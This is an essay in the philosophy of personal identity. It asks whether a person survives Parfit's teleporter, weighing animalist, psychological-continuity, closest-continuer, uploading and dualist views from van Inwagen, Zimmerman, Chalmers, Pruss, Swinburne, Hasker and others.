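A watchmaker who takes a watch apart for cleaning gives you back the same watch, although for an hour it was only a tray of parts. So perhaps reassembly does preserve some things, and van Inwagen is too strict about the atoms. But this doesn't help the traveller to Mars, because a watchmaker who melts down your watch and makes another from the drawings has given you a new watch, however good the drawings were.

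Van Inwagen thinks people are like the manuscript. The atoms in your body are where they are because of the processes that make up your life, such as breathing and the repair of tissue. If someone burns to ash and God reassembles the atoms, the atoms will be where they are because of a miracle. Van Inwagen concludes that the result is a new person who looks like the old one. He even says he would be willing to argue that this new person would not speak any language or have any memories, though the person would seem to.

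Van Inwagen later turned this into a principle about organisms, which Atkinson (2016) sets out in *Conceivability, possibility and the resurrection of material beings*. A life, in van Inwagen's sense, is an event in which a group of particles keeps up its own complicated organisation. An organism that exists now and an organism that exists later are the same organism if and only if the particles that make up each are caught up in the same life. The two groups need not have any particles in common.

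In *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival*, Dean Zimmerman (1999) says that a process that runs through the memory banks of a *Star Trek* teleporter may preserve the body's structure, but is not a single life, because for a while nothing alive is keeping itself going. He says the same of a process that runs through a blueprint in the mind of God.

This leaves van Inwagen with a serious problem, because he believes in the resurrection but knows that corpses are destroyed. In 1978 he suggested that God might secretly remove each person's body, or perhaps just the brain, at the moment of death and leave a lookalike to burn or rot. Few philosophers have liked this idea. Zimmerman compares it to the suggestion that God buried dinosaur bones to test our faith.

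In a 1997 postscript, van Inwagen said he had been too quick to call this the only way, and that the story was probably false. But he was still inclined to believe that God somehow preserves a remnant of each of us, a "naked kernel" in St Paul's phrase. Two years earlier he had written that there must be "some sort of material and causal continuity" between him and any future person who is him.

If van Inwagen had secretly believed in souls, he would not have needed to suggest that God takes away corpses. He could have said that the soul waits somewhere until God gives it a new body. His sincerity doesn't prove that his view is true, and he may be wrong about manuscripts as well as people. But his view is coherent on its face, and it implies that a perfect duplicate would be somebody else. Unless someone can find a contradiction in it, that is enough to refute the claim that the original's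 death *entails* a soul.

### New matter in an old body

The most popular argument against this view starts from the fact Hanson appealed to, that your body is always swapping matter with its surroundings. If you have already survived that, the argument goes, you can't object to the teleporter for giving you new atoms, because it only does in an hour what your body does over many years.

Some parts of the body are replaced more than others. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s sharply raised the amount of carbon-14 in the air, and a cell's DNA keeps roughly the level present when the cell formed. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden used this to date human cells and found that neurons in the cerebral cortex are generally about as old as the person. In rats, some of the proteins in the nuclei of brain cells also last for a large part of the animal's life. So it's a myth that the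 whole body is replaced every few years. But a cell can last for eighty years while replacing most of its molecules, so even the oldest neurons don't keep all their original matter.

The case for bodily continuity should not rest on these long-lived parts. If biologists discovered that neurons replace all their atoms within a month, nobody would conclude that we had all been dying every month. Animalists can accept however much replacement biologists find.

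Van Inwagen's argument starts from the fact that the body replaces its matter over time. Perhaps none of the atoms in him now were in him when he was ten. If so, God could gather the ten-year-old's atoms and arrange them as they were in 1952, without harming the adult. If having the right atoms in the right arrangement were enough, the boy and the adult would both be Peter van Inwagen, and each could truly say to the other, "You are me." Van Inwagen thinks this is impossible, and concludes that having the same atoms in the same arrangement is not enough to make someone the same person.

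Others conclude that what lasts must be a pattern, since the matter doesn't. An essay in The New Atlantis objects that believers in brain scanning always end up with some word that plays the role of "soul", which traditionally named what stays in place while the body exchanges its atoms. But an organism, which is neither a pattern nor a soul, can also persist through that exchange. Zimmerman mentions that a hurricane is a pale imitation of a life in van Inwagen's sense. It constantly draws in new air but remains the same storm. If another storm with exactly the same shape forms the next month, it is a second hurricane.

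When you eat an egg, your cells break down its proteins and build the pieces into muscle, so a living body that already exists puts the new atoms in place. On Mars, the replicator puts the atoms in place by following a record of the original body. That body contributes to the result only because the record describes it, just as a demolished house contributes to a copy built from a record of it.

Zimmerman states the general requirement more exactly. For any moment in the life of a persisting physical object, the object's state during some stretch of time leading up to that moment must be part of the cause of its state at that moment. (He speaks of a stretch of time because, if time is continuous, there is no moment immediately before.) Philosophers call this *immanent causation*, meaning that the object's earlier states help to cause its later ones directly, not by way of something outside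 it.

Distance doesn't prevent a body from continuing, and Zimmerman thinks that a gap in time might not either. Suppose that every particle in your body had the power to vanish and reappear one yard to the left, keeping its place relative to all the others. Your body would then have caused its own reappearance, and he sees no reason to say that you had died. For a body to survive a gap in time, he requires that nothing during the gap be enough by itself to produce the later body. Parfit's machine fails this test because, while the traveller is nowhere, the record and the replicator are enough to produce the man on Mars.

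So the difference between gradual replacement and rebuilding is real, and philosophers didn't invent it to get a verdict about teleporters. But it is doubtful whether the difference can justify all the conclusions van Inwagen draws from it. Atkinson gives the example of Mary, who dies of a heart attack and lies at room temperature for fifteen minutes before God repairs her organs and restarts them. On van Inwagen's view, the woman who gets up is not Mary, because Mary's life ended and this one is new. Her family would find that very hard to accept, and I suspect most readers would too.

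A materialist with a more relaxed view could say that Mary's body lasted through those fifteen minutes, dead but mostly intact, and that she came back to life when it revived. The traveller to Mars, whose body is gone, still wouldn't survive on this view. Cases in between, like those in the middle of Parfit's range of operations, belong to the grey area that a materialist can accept.

### Can one helium atom replace another?

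The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a different argument, from physics, in *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* (19 April 2008). He asks you to imagine clicking your fingers to swap two helium atoms in a balloon without either crossing the space between them. According to quantum mechanics, the balloon is the same configuration before and after the swap, and there is no fact about which atom is which. Yudkowsky says it is therefore nonsense to picture a balloon that looks the same but has two of its atoms in new positions.

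The mathematics behind this is fairly simple. Physicists describe two particles with a function ψ(x₁, x₂), whose squared size gives the probability of finding one particle at x₁ and the other at x₂. For identical particles of the kind called bosons, which include helium-4 atoms, swapping the two changes nothing:

ψ(x₂, x₁) = ψ(x₁, x₂)

For identical fermions, such as electrons, the swap only reverses the sign:

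ψ(x₂, x₁) = −ψ(x₁, x₂)

The squared size is the same either way, so no measurement could reveal that a swap had taken place.

This has testable consequences. If you toss two coins, there are four equally likely results, and you get one head and one tail half the time, because either coin could be the head. If you have two identical bosons, each with two equally available states, there are only three equally likely results in the simplest case, and you find one particle in each state a third of the time. This is because swapping the two particles doesn't produce a different result.

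A summary of the post on the forum LessWrong, *[SEQ RERUN] Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms*, draws the moral that you are still you, no matter "which" atoms you are made of. If the physics is as Yudkowsky describes it, this defeats one reason for fearing the teleporter. You can't say that you die because the replica has the wrong electrons, if no electron is the wrong one. (Not every interpretation of quantum mechanics agrees. David Bohm's, for instance, gives each particle its own path through space.)

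Animalists never said that you need particular electrons to survive. Zimmerman had already noted in 1999 that many people take fermions and bosons to "lack individuality", and that a body may therefore never strictly consist of the same particles from one moment to the next. This didn't trouble him, because on the view he was discussing, the causal process is what matters for a life.

Swapping two helium atoms also differs from teleportation because it leaves the balloon exactly as it was. The teleporter starts with a man on Earth and a supply of raw matter on Mars, and ends with ash on Earth and a man on Mars, which is a different configuration. If the machine leaves the original alive, there are two men on different planets. The fact that their electrons have no individual identities doesn't make them one man, just as it doesn't make two balloons of helium one balloon.

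Even if particles have no identity of their own, I don't think the physics shows that the things made of them have none, or that there is only structure. Even when there is no fact about which electron is which, there is normally a fact about how many there are, and there are plenty of facts about which events caused which. A defender of bodily continuity needs only facts like these. But if particles have no identity, the defender can't appeal to the body's being made of the same matter and has to rely on its causal history.

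### If your brain went elsewhere

The best-known objection to animalism is based on a transplant. Suppose surgeons move your cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into another head. The person who wakes up with it remembers your life and is sure that she is you, and most people agree with her. But an animal can't move with its cerebrum, just as it can't move with a transplanted liver. With its lower brain still in place, the animal may be left behind, still breathing. If she is you, then you and the animal are now in different places, so you were never the same thing.

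Olson admits that this is hard to resist, and tries to explain why it might mislead us. In real life, someone who remembers your past and has your character is always you, so we naturally treat psychological continuity as proof that someone is you. But it can't be proof in every possible case, because in Parfit's case of the divided brain, both recipients are psychologically continuous with you, and they can't both be you. Olson thinks that, given this exception, we shouldn't be shocked to find another. He then asks whether it is less likely that you wouldn't go with your cerebrum than that there are no animals, that no animal can think, or that two thinkers are sitting in your chair.

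Paul Snowdon, another animalist, more directly attacks the intuition that a person must go where his brain goes. Suppose that you have a tumour that will kill you unless doctors replace your brain with a healthy one from a donor. The operation will wipe out your memories and plans, and may give you the donor's instead. Snowdon thinks it isn't obvious whether you would survive this. The operation might save your life, even though the loss would be terrible. If so, the man who wakes up may be you with the donor's brain.

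I find this reply the weakest. If I were told that I would wake up with a stranger's memories and none of my own, I would not feel that the doctors had saved me. But there are other replies. Some philosophers, sometimes called new animalists, think that the animal does go with its brain. On their view, the surgeons cut the animal down to a very small size, carry it across the room and give it new parts. And the case is no problem for people who think that you need only the same brain to survive.

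Whether or not you would go with your brain in a transplant, the case gives little reason to think that you would survive teleportation to Mars. A transplant moves an organ from one head to another, and some people think that you would move with it, but the scanner leaves no organ to move. You could therefore be certain, without contradiction, that a transplant would give you a new body and that the teleporter would destroy you.

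Cases of division raise a more damaging problem for these materialists. Van Inwagen says that if an organism splits into two equally good halves, it ceases to exist and two new organisms begin. Zimmerman imagines a creature with two brains and two organs that regulate its body, where one set of brain and organ is enough to run the body. If you destroyed one set, the creature would survive with the other. If you instead removed that set and kept it alive in a second body, then by van Inwagen's rule the original creature would die, although exactly the same things had happened to the half that stayed. So whether the creature survives with one set depends on what happens to the other set. In 1995, van Inwagen himself had called it "utterly incoherent" to suppose that a man's identity could depend on atoms outside him.

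Believers in souls can answer that the soul may have gone with one half or the other. Zimmerman, who is a substance dualist, thinks that almost every materialist will have to accept the strange result. The exceptions are those who believe that people extend through time as roads extend through space. They can say that there were two people all along who shared their early life, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. The strange result is a real problem for the bodily view, but the psychological view has the same problem.

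### Why care about this body?

Even if the original dies, someone may ask why that matters, since the replica's heart and liver are just as good. Caring about this particular body can then look like superstition.

An animalist will say that the question is badly put, because it suggests that you and your body are two things and that you could exchange your body for another. If you are the animal, no such exchange is possible, and the scanner destroys you when it destroys your body. Asking why you should care about that is like asking why you should care about dying.

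Van Inwagen does care what happens to his body, and his reasons are nearly the opposite of those a hidden dualist would have. He contrasts the death of Socrates, who talked calmly with his friends before drinking the poison, with the agony of Jesus in Gethsemane. Socrates was calm because he thought that only his body would die, which van Inwagen calls an illusion. It frightens van Inwagen that he will one day be made of dead flesh, even if only for a time, and he says that this fear is different from the fear of not existing. "I am, after all, an animal", he writes. On his account, believing in the soul removes much of the horror of losing the body.

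A fear can be sincere and still be unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that tests what we care about. Surgeons are going to put your brain into my head, and the person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of us pays a large sum beforehand. If we are both completely selfish, which of us should pay? Most animalists have to say that the person in pain will be me, with a new brain. But that person will remember your life, not mine, so it is tempting to think that you should pay.

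Olson leaves room for this. He says that most of us find mental continuity more interesting and important than "brute physical continuity", and that when we hear a story we care far more about who has whose mind than about which animal is which. An animalist can therefore agree that you should pay, and that your selfish concern ought to follow your psychology even when you don't go with it. But if concern can follow psychology into another person's head, it may also be able to follow it into the replica on Mars. An animalist who says this can believe that the machine will kill her and still have little reason to stay out of it. If she wants to hold both that the machine will kill her and that she should fear it, she has to insist that identity itself matters, or agree with Unger that the brain is what matters.

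## Would a copy of your brain produce the same person?

People who expect to wake up on Mars often argue that the brain produces the mind, so a replica brain with exactly the structure yours had will produce your mind too, and that you are wherever your mind is. On this view, you don't need to keep your old brain, because another brain can produce the same mind, just as another piano can produce the same sonata.

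Most materialists accept that the brain produces the mind, or something close to that. If so, two brains that are exactly alike should produce two minds that are exactly alike, just as the same dough baked in two identical ovens should produce two separate loaves that nobody can tell apart. To conclude that the replica has *your* mind, you also have to assume that minds that are exactly alike are one and the same mind, and no discovery about how brains work could establish that.

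John Danaher finds the same gap in arguments for mind uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. In IEET's *Can we upload our minds?*, he points out that even if engineers could copy a mind, it wouldn't follow that the copy was the same person. If anything, he thinks it seems the copy would be a different person, since two copies of a thing exist independently of each other.

### Conscious, but who?

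A theory of consciousness might seem to supply the missing step. The *identity theory* is the view that conscious states just are brain states, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. *Functionalists* think that a state is pain because of its causes and effects, so anything with the right organisation could be in pain, whatever it is made of. *Biological* theorists think that only living things can be conscious.

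A functionalist will expect a computer that simulates your brain to be conscious if the simulation is good enough, and a biological theorist won't. An identity theorist who thinks pain is the firing of certain neurons will object that the computer has no neurons. These disagreements don't extend to the replica on Mars, because it has a living human brain in the same state as yours. John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that a program could give a computer a mind, wrote in 1980 that exactly duplicating the causes could duplicate the effects.

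So the replica is conscious on all three theories, but none of them determines whether he is you. On the identity theory, which ties the mind most closely to the brain, your headache is an event in your brain and the replica's is an event in his, so there are two headaches. This doesn't prove that he is somebody else, because yesterday's headache and today's are also two events, and both can be yours. The theory explains what a headache is but not what makes two headaches belong to the same person.

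Functionalism looks more promising for the traveller, since it allows the same kind of mind to run on different hardware. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) defends a view of this kind with a thought experiment. Suppose engineers replace your neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input just as the old neurons did. Your consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade away or stay. A sudden loss is hard to believe, because one neuron would have to make the difference between a full mental life and none. If your consciousness fades, at some point you will have lost much of your experience, perhaps seeing only in black and white, while you sincerely tell your family that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that you would most likely stay fully conscious. A biological theorist can answer that your reports prove little,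 because Chalmers has stipulated that the new parts will keep your behaviour the same whatever happens to your experience.

If Chalmers is right, consciousness is what he calls an *organizational invariant*, meaning that any two systems with the same causal organization have the same conscious states. Being a computer is also an organizational invariant, since a simulated computer is a computer, but wetness is not, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

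Even if the right organisation is enough to make someone conscious, it isn't enough to make them a particular person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and therefore has the same organisation and the same kinds of experience. If somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still die.

This example leaves out how the replica is connected to you. The twin has his own history, but the machine built the replica from a record of you. People who trust the teleporter can say that the replica is you because his memories and character came from yours, not just because his brain has the same structure.

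### The traveller who stays behind

Parfit tests this idea in the second half of his story. The traveller has used the machine for years, but one day he presses the green button and finds himself still on Earth. He learns from a card the attendant hands him that the New Scanner records his blueprint without destroying his body. If he waits an hour, he can talk to himself on Mars over the intercom. Then a man tells him that the New Scanner seems to be damaging people's hearts, and that although he will be quite healthy on Mars, here on Earth he must expect his heart to fail within days.

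This is the Branch-Line Case. The replica's memories and character come from the traveller exactly as they did on every earlier trip, so if that is enough to make someone the traveller, the man on Mars is the traveller. The man on Earth seems to be the traveller as well, since he walked into the cubicle and out again in the same body. Call the traveller before the scan T, the man on Earth afterwards E, and the man on Mars M:

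1. E = T
2. M = T
3. Therefore, E = M

The conclusion follows because identity is transitive and if M is T, then T is M. But the conclusion is false. As Parfit says, when the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing. Soon E will be dead while M has another forty years to live, and nobody can be dead and alive at the same time.

Most people respond by denying that the man on Mars is the traveller. If they are right, being copied from someone is not enough to make you that person. But the Replicator on Mars did the same thing on every earlier trip, working from the same kind of record. If it made a new person when the scanner on Earth left the traveller alive, why didn't it make a new person when the scanner burned him up?

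### Ways out, and what they cost

Many philosophers who think you survive through psychological continuity add a *non-branching condition*: a future person is you only if he is the only person at that time who is psychologically continuous with you. The replica is then the traveller on ordinary trips, when he is the only such person, but not in the Branch-Line Case.

But the condition applies to both men. If copying counts as psychological continuity, the man on Earth also has a rival, so he isn't the traveller either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, in general, someone could then kill you by copying your brain state into another brain, without physically harming you. In Parfit's story, the traveller on Earth would cease to exist while complaining to the attendant, as soon as the Replicator finished its work millions of miles away, and a new person would continue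 the conversation in his place.

Critics object that whether you survive shouldn't depend on what happens to someone else. Parfit (2007), in *Persons, bodies, and human beings*, replies that identity can depend on outside facts, just as being an only child depends on not having brothers or sisters. The comparison doesn't remove the strangeness, because you can stop being an only child without anything happening to you, whereas ceasing to exist is normally something that happens to you. Parfit can answer that ceasing to exist needn't be so terrible if someone continuous with you carries on, but this depends on his further claim that identity isn't what matters.

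Robert Nozick's 1981 *closest-continuer theory* fits most people's reactions better. On this theory, you survive as whoever continues you most closely, provided he continues you closely enough and there is no tie. In the Branch-Line Case, the man on Earth has the traveller's brain as well as his memories, so he is the traveller. On an ordinary trip, only ash remains on Earth, so the man on Mars is the closest continuer.

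But suppose you wake up on Mars and hear that the scanner may have jammed. If it destroyed the body on Earth, you are forty years old and have a wife. If it didn't, you are a few minutes old and have never met her. You have to radio Earth to find out which, although the answer makes no difference to your body, your brain or how you came to have them. *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival* similarly objects that factors we ordinarily think irrelevant would decide whether someone survives. The paper also reports Zimmerman's advice to Christian materialists to "learn to live with the closest continuer theory".

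Some dependence on outside facts may be unavoidable. The relation between the traveller and the man on Mars is the same whether or not anyone survives on Earth. If they are one person when nobody survives on Earth and two when somebody does, the difference must lie outside that relation. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends Nozick along these lines, arguing that nobody can solve the problem from the internal facts alone.

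Nozick's theory has another problem. As *Extended Identity and Forensic Personhood* explains, he lets closeness depend on how the person measures it. So if two travellers go through the same machine, one who cares about his memories and one who cares about his original body, the first may survive on Mars while the second dies.

David Lewis avoids the contradiction by claiming that there was more than one traveller. He thinks people have temporal parts, or stages, as a football match has a first half and a second half. Two people can share their early stages. In the Branch-Line Case, E and M both stepped into the cubicle, and "T" was an ambiguous name for the two of them. We don't notice this because, as Parfit explains in his discussion of Lewis, we count people before a division by *identity-up-to-that-time*, so two people who have shared every stage so far count as one.

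On this view, nobody dies because of a copy, and nobody is identical with two people. But how many people are in the cubicle depends on what the machine will do next. If the scanner works properly, there is one. If it fails, there are two, with exactly the same thoughts. Both think "I hope I get to Mars", but only one of them does.

Parfit also asks whether the early stage of one person is psychologically continuous with the later stage of the other. In the teleporter case it plainly is. Before the scan, the man who will die on Earth is as continuous with the next forty years on Mars as the man who will live them. If continuity is all he should care about, he has nothing to regret. But he will still be dead within days. Lewis's theory was supposed to keep identity and continuity together, and it fails to do so here because the man is continuous with a later life that he will not live.

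Someone who thinks a person is a type can accept that the traveller is in both places, as a novel is in all its copies. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, Hauskeller (2012) replies that a book needs a reader. Two people reading *Ulysses* at the same pace, so absorbed that nothing else was in their minds, would still be two readers. He thinks a mind similarly needs a self whose mind it is.

This reply will not persuade anyone who doubts that there is a self in addition to the mind. Danaher also doubts that Hauskeller's rebuttals succeed.

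A simpler difficulty is that people, unlike novels, have feelings. The man on Earth will feel his heart attack, and belonging to the same type as the man on Mars, as two copies of a novel do, gives him no share in that man's health. The two men also start to differ at once, since one is getting bad news while the other is looking at Mars. If the type covers only people who are exactly alike, they stop being the same person within seconds, and you stop being the person you were a minute ago. If it is loose enough to cover both men, "the same person" means something like "the same novel in a revised edition", which is much less than the dying man was hoping for.

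Arnold Zuboff goes further. He thinks the experience of being you, here and now, has a quality of immediacy that is the same in every brain, so there is only one self. Hauskeller points out that uploading would then be unnecessary, because you would live on in other people anyway.

Parfit himself avoids the problem by denying that identity is what matters. The man on Earth is about to die, but Parfit thinks his prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. In *A Response*, Parfit admits that he would find this hard to believe if it happened to him. In the story, the replica tries to console the dying man by promising to love his wife, bring up his children and finish his book. The dying man recently used the same thoughts to console a friend, and now finds that they help very little.

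Accepting Parfit's view would also change how you think about tomorrow. He says that if you knew a replica of you would be in pain after your death, you wouldn't dread that pain as you dread your own. But on his view, you are no closer to yourself tomorrow than to a replica. He reports that when he reconvinces himself of this, it stuns his concern for his own future for a while. *You Survive Teletransportation* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. It argues that the teleporter doesn't differ in any relevant way from ordinary survival, so if you survive from day to day, you also survive the teleporter. But it adds that this may leave you with little selfish reason to care about surviving in either case.

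### Is a copied memory yours?

The non-branching condition and the closest-continuer theory let you survive the ordinary trip to Mars only if you can survive by being copied when there is no rival. Shoemaker accepts that you can and Unger denies it in their dispute over *brain-state transfer*, in which a machine copies one brain's contents into another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the dispute to disagreement about what sort of causal dependence counts, since the man who wakes up has inherited your mental states, but in what it calls "a funny way".

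An apparent memory of an experience is a real memory only if the experience caused it in the right way. Parfit gives the example of a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. His companion, who shouted something just before the fall, later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout, and he did hear it. But people never remember the last few experiences before such a blow, so his apparent memory comes only from what his companion told him and isn't a real memory of the shout.

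The replica's case is stronger than the climber's, because the scanner reads the traces in your brain and reproduces them, whereas the climber's brain never kept a trace of the shout. Parfit compares this to an artificial eye that sends the optic nerve the same electrical patterns as a natural one. Perhaps someone with this eye doesn't strictly *see*, if seeing requires a normal eye, but what he has is just as good. Parfit thinks the same could be true of psychological continuity with an abnormal cause.

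The comparison works well for individual memories but less well for the whole person, because the blind man exists throughout and receives the new eye. If the scanner has destroyed you, nobody already exists on Mars to receive your memories. Someone on Unger's side can therefore accept artificial eyes, and even a few artificial memories, without accepting that you survive the teleporter.

A materialist who agrees with Shoemaker also has to explain what moved. If you are a material thing, and you were in one head on Monday and another on Tuesday, it seems that some material thing must have moved between them, but only a signal did. The materialist can reply that a wave crosses a lake although the water stays roughly where it was. That reply is fair, but it commits the materialist to the view that a person is more like a wave than a stone.

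Pruss (2006), in *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, offers an argument against copying that doesn't rely on anyone's intuitions about what moves. Suppose that a string of N ones and zeros can describe a brain state, in enough detail to capture the mind that goes with it. A machine called the Combiner reads the brains of two people, A and B, one bit at a time, destroying them as it goes, and imposes a single string on a third brain. It works like this:

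- If the two bits match, the Combiner passes on that bit.
- If they differ, it checks its setting. On setting X it passes on A's bit, and on setting Y it passes on B's.

On setting X, the third brain always ends up exactly like A's. So if copying can carry a person from one brain to another, A wakes up in the third brain on setting X, and B wakes up in it on setting Y.

Suppose that the brains of A and B happen to be exactly alike. Every pair of bits will match, so the Combiner will never check its setting. Pruss imagines that the setting is a letter in a sealed envelope, which the machine would open only if it found a mismatch. If the setting still decides who wakes up, then A lives or dies because of what somebody wrote on a piece of paper that is never read, which Pruss thinks is absurd.

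A defender of copying could say that A and B have merged, and that neither survives because of the non-branching condition. But then A would survive if B's brain differed from his by a single bit, and die if the two were identical, even though the Combiner would produce the same brain either way. Pruss also considers the reply that both survive in the way that matters. He objects that on setting X, the third brain would have followed A's if the two had differed, so its match with B's is only a coincidence.

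He presents all this as a draft that doesn't entirely convince him. The case is a real problem for anyone who thinks both that copying moves people from place to place and that there is always a definite answer about who has arrived. Parfit can say that there is no answer here, and that A and B each know everything they need to know. People who think survival requires bodily continuity don't face this problem, because on their view the Combiner kills both A and B.

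### All at once or one neuron at a time

Chalmers applies these problems to uploading in two arguments with opposite conclusions. In one of them, somebody uploads Dave into a computer without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's friends and possessions because he *is* Dave. The argument then runs:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
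2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, then he is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

This is the Branch-Line Case with a computer in place of the replica, and the same replies are available. A closest-continuer theorist will say that DigiDave would be Dave if BioDave didn't exist. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the upload as a division, in which Dave survives as both beings without being identical to both.

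*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) describes a common argument that the upload, DigiDave, is a copy and not Dave himself, because Dave's stream of consciousness stays with his old body. The philosopher Wang Huaping argues more generally that uploading is pointless if the upload isn't conscious, and that if it is conscious, its consciousness belongs to it and no longer to me. But the second half of this dilemma assumes that the upload isn't me, which is what it needs to prove. If the upload is me, any consciousness that belongs to it also belongs to me.

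Chalmers's argument on the other side starts with a slower procedure. Each month, engineers replace one per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same job. Let Daveₙ be the system after n months:

1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.
3. Therefore, Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.

Anyone who denies that Dave survives each month's change can be asked about a version of the procedure that replaces one neuron at a time, and would then have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a man. Chalmers adds that if Dave stays awake throughout, he will have a single stream of consciousness, which Chalmers regards as an extremely strong reason to think that Dave is still there.

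If Dave can survive the procedure over a hundred months, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over a few hours or minutes. The fastest version replaces everything at once, which is instant destructive uploading. Chalmers suggests that if Dave survives the gradual version, he may survive the instant one too. The same reasoning applies to the teleporter, with new cells in place of silicon.

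Hauskeller rejects the argument that a person survives if their parts are replaced gradually. He discusses the inventor Ray Kurzweil's example of a man called Jack, who gets a cochlear implant, then better eyes, then better memory, until nothing biological remains. Kurzweil thinks he is still Jack. Hauskeller answers that a long series of small steps can still cross a real boundary. If you cool water from 20 degrees, one degree at a time, nothing dramatic happens until it turns to ice.

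That is true, but we can see water freeze. If Jack disappears at some point in the series, the man in the chair will go on talking as if nothing had happened, and no test will show when Jack disappeared. Because Hauskeller insists that a person either is the same self or isn't, he seems to need the hidden critical point that Parfit found incredible.

A better reply is that repairing a thing differs from rebuilding it from a record, however long the repairs take. In the gradual procedure, every new circuit joins a working brain, while in the instant procedure there is no working brain to join. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply, though he wonders how far we can generalise from ships, where the difference seems natural, to people. Very fast replacement will fall into the grey area that a materialist can accept anyway.

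Chalmers doesn't claim to know which side is right. His instincts favour optimism about destructive uploading, but he says he would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, and he would choose it over the destructive kind.

### Who is the dualist now?

Some people who distrust uploading in turn accuse its defenders of dualism. Searle argued in 1980 that the hope of creating a mind by writing a program makes sense only if you assume that the brain doesn't matter to the mind. If a mind is a program, and the same program can run on neurons, silicon or water pipes, then the mind has no essential connection with any of them. Searle called this a strong form of dualism and was amused that AI researchers so often attacked dualism.

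But he also said that it wasn't the traditional Cartesian kind, since it doesn't involve two sorts of substance. He objected that these researchers separated the mind from the specific biology that produces it. That objection has little to do with Parfit's replica, whose brain has the same biology as the original.

Hauskeller's charge of Cartesian substance dualism is stronger, and some enthusiasts for uploading talk as if the mind were information that could leave the brain. He quotes claims that living things are "walking algorithms" and that everything happening in the universe is information. He calls this "information idealism" and replies that awareness is a way of processing information, not a further piece of it, so two people could have the same information in their minds and still be two people.

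That may be a good objection to the claim that a person is nothing but information, but it doesn't show that the claim is dualist. A waltz can be played on a piano or a violin without being a separate substance that exists between performances. A pattern exists only in the things that have it or, if you believe in abstract objects, in the way that numbers do, without feeling anything. Descartes' soul, by contrast, is supposed to be a particular thing that thinks, has experiences and could go on doing so without a body.

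Souls are more like bodies than like patterns in that each soul is a particular thing, or token. A perfect duplicate of your soul, if you have one, would be somebody else's soul, just as a perfect duplicate of your body is another body. A pattern can have any number of instances, and someone who identifies you with a pattern has given up the idea that you are one particular thing, material or otherwise.

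The accusation has more force against people who want the pattern to *travel*. Suppose the traveller learns, just before he presses the button, that the New Scanner will leave a dying man on Earth and a healthy one on Mars, and he hopes to be the healthy one. He is hoping that something will go to Mars and not stay behind. A soul could do that, but the pattern can't, because it will be in both places as soon as the Replicator finishes.

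## What would an immaterial soul explain about survival?

If the traveller has a soul, it might go to Mars and leave nothing of him behind, as he hopes, or it might not go. The scanner burns his body, but the soul isn't part of the body, so a dualist can't tell from the burning alone whether the traveller has died. The dualist would also have to know what ties a soul to a body, and whether it could tie the traveller's soul to the replica's body. Dualists disagree about this, so they also disagree about whether the traveller survives.

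### Would your soul go to Mars?

René Descartes thought that the mind has no size, shape or location, and that it could exist without matter. But he also said that he and his body were so mingled that they made up a single thing, unlike a sailor steering a ship. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind*, he thought the soul interacts with the body mainly at the pineal gland, a small gland deep in the brain. On his account, a decision to move makes the gland push "spirits" towards the muscles, and light from an animal forms an image on the gland, which makes the soul see the animal.

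On this view the traveller's soul survives the scanner, since it doesn't need a brain to exist. The replica has a pineal gland just like the original's, and the theory allows the soul to join the new body but doesn't guarantee that it will. Descartes believed that God joins souls to bodies, so whether the traveller's soul joins the replica would depend on God.

Richard Swinburne, an Oxford philosopher of religion, is the best-known living defender of a view like this. In a lecture, ThinkND's *I am My Soul*, he says that each of us on Earth has a body and a soul, but only the soul is essential. When he says he weighs ten stone, he means that the body connected to his soul does. He accepts that a developing brain causes a soul to exist, perhaps around the seventh month of pregnancy, but he thinks no law of nature could determine *which* soul it causes. On his view, each soul has what philosophers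 call a "thisness", which makes it that soul and no other, whatever its thoughts, memories or other properties. Hasker (2021), in *Swinburne's Are We Bodies or Souls?*, quotes an earlier remark by Swinburne: "It needs either God or chance to allocate bodies to persons."

If that is right, a working brain on Mars might well have a soul, and God could ensure it was the traveller's. Nobody could check whose soul it was, because a brain with the traveller's soul and one with a stranger's might be alike in every cell, and both people would say that the journey had gone well.

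William Hasker, the American philosopher who reports this, is also a dualist, but his theory implies a much worse outcome for the traveller. He defends *emergent dualism*, on which any sufficiently complex brain generates a soul. Zimmerman (2005) explains in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind* that such a soul still depends on its brain for most of its operations, and even for its continued existence. Hasker also suggests that a soul's identity depends on its having emerged from a particular brain, at a particular time and in a particular way. The brain on Mars would then generate a new soul, because it is a different brain. The old soul would have lost the brain that sustained it, and would presumably perish unless God kept it in existence.

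The dualist theory that most clearly implies that the teleporter kills the traveller is Hasker's, which ties survival closely to biology. On his view, the traveller dies because the scanner destroys his brain, and many materialists give the same reason.

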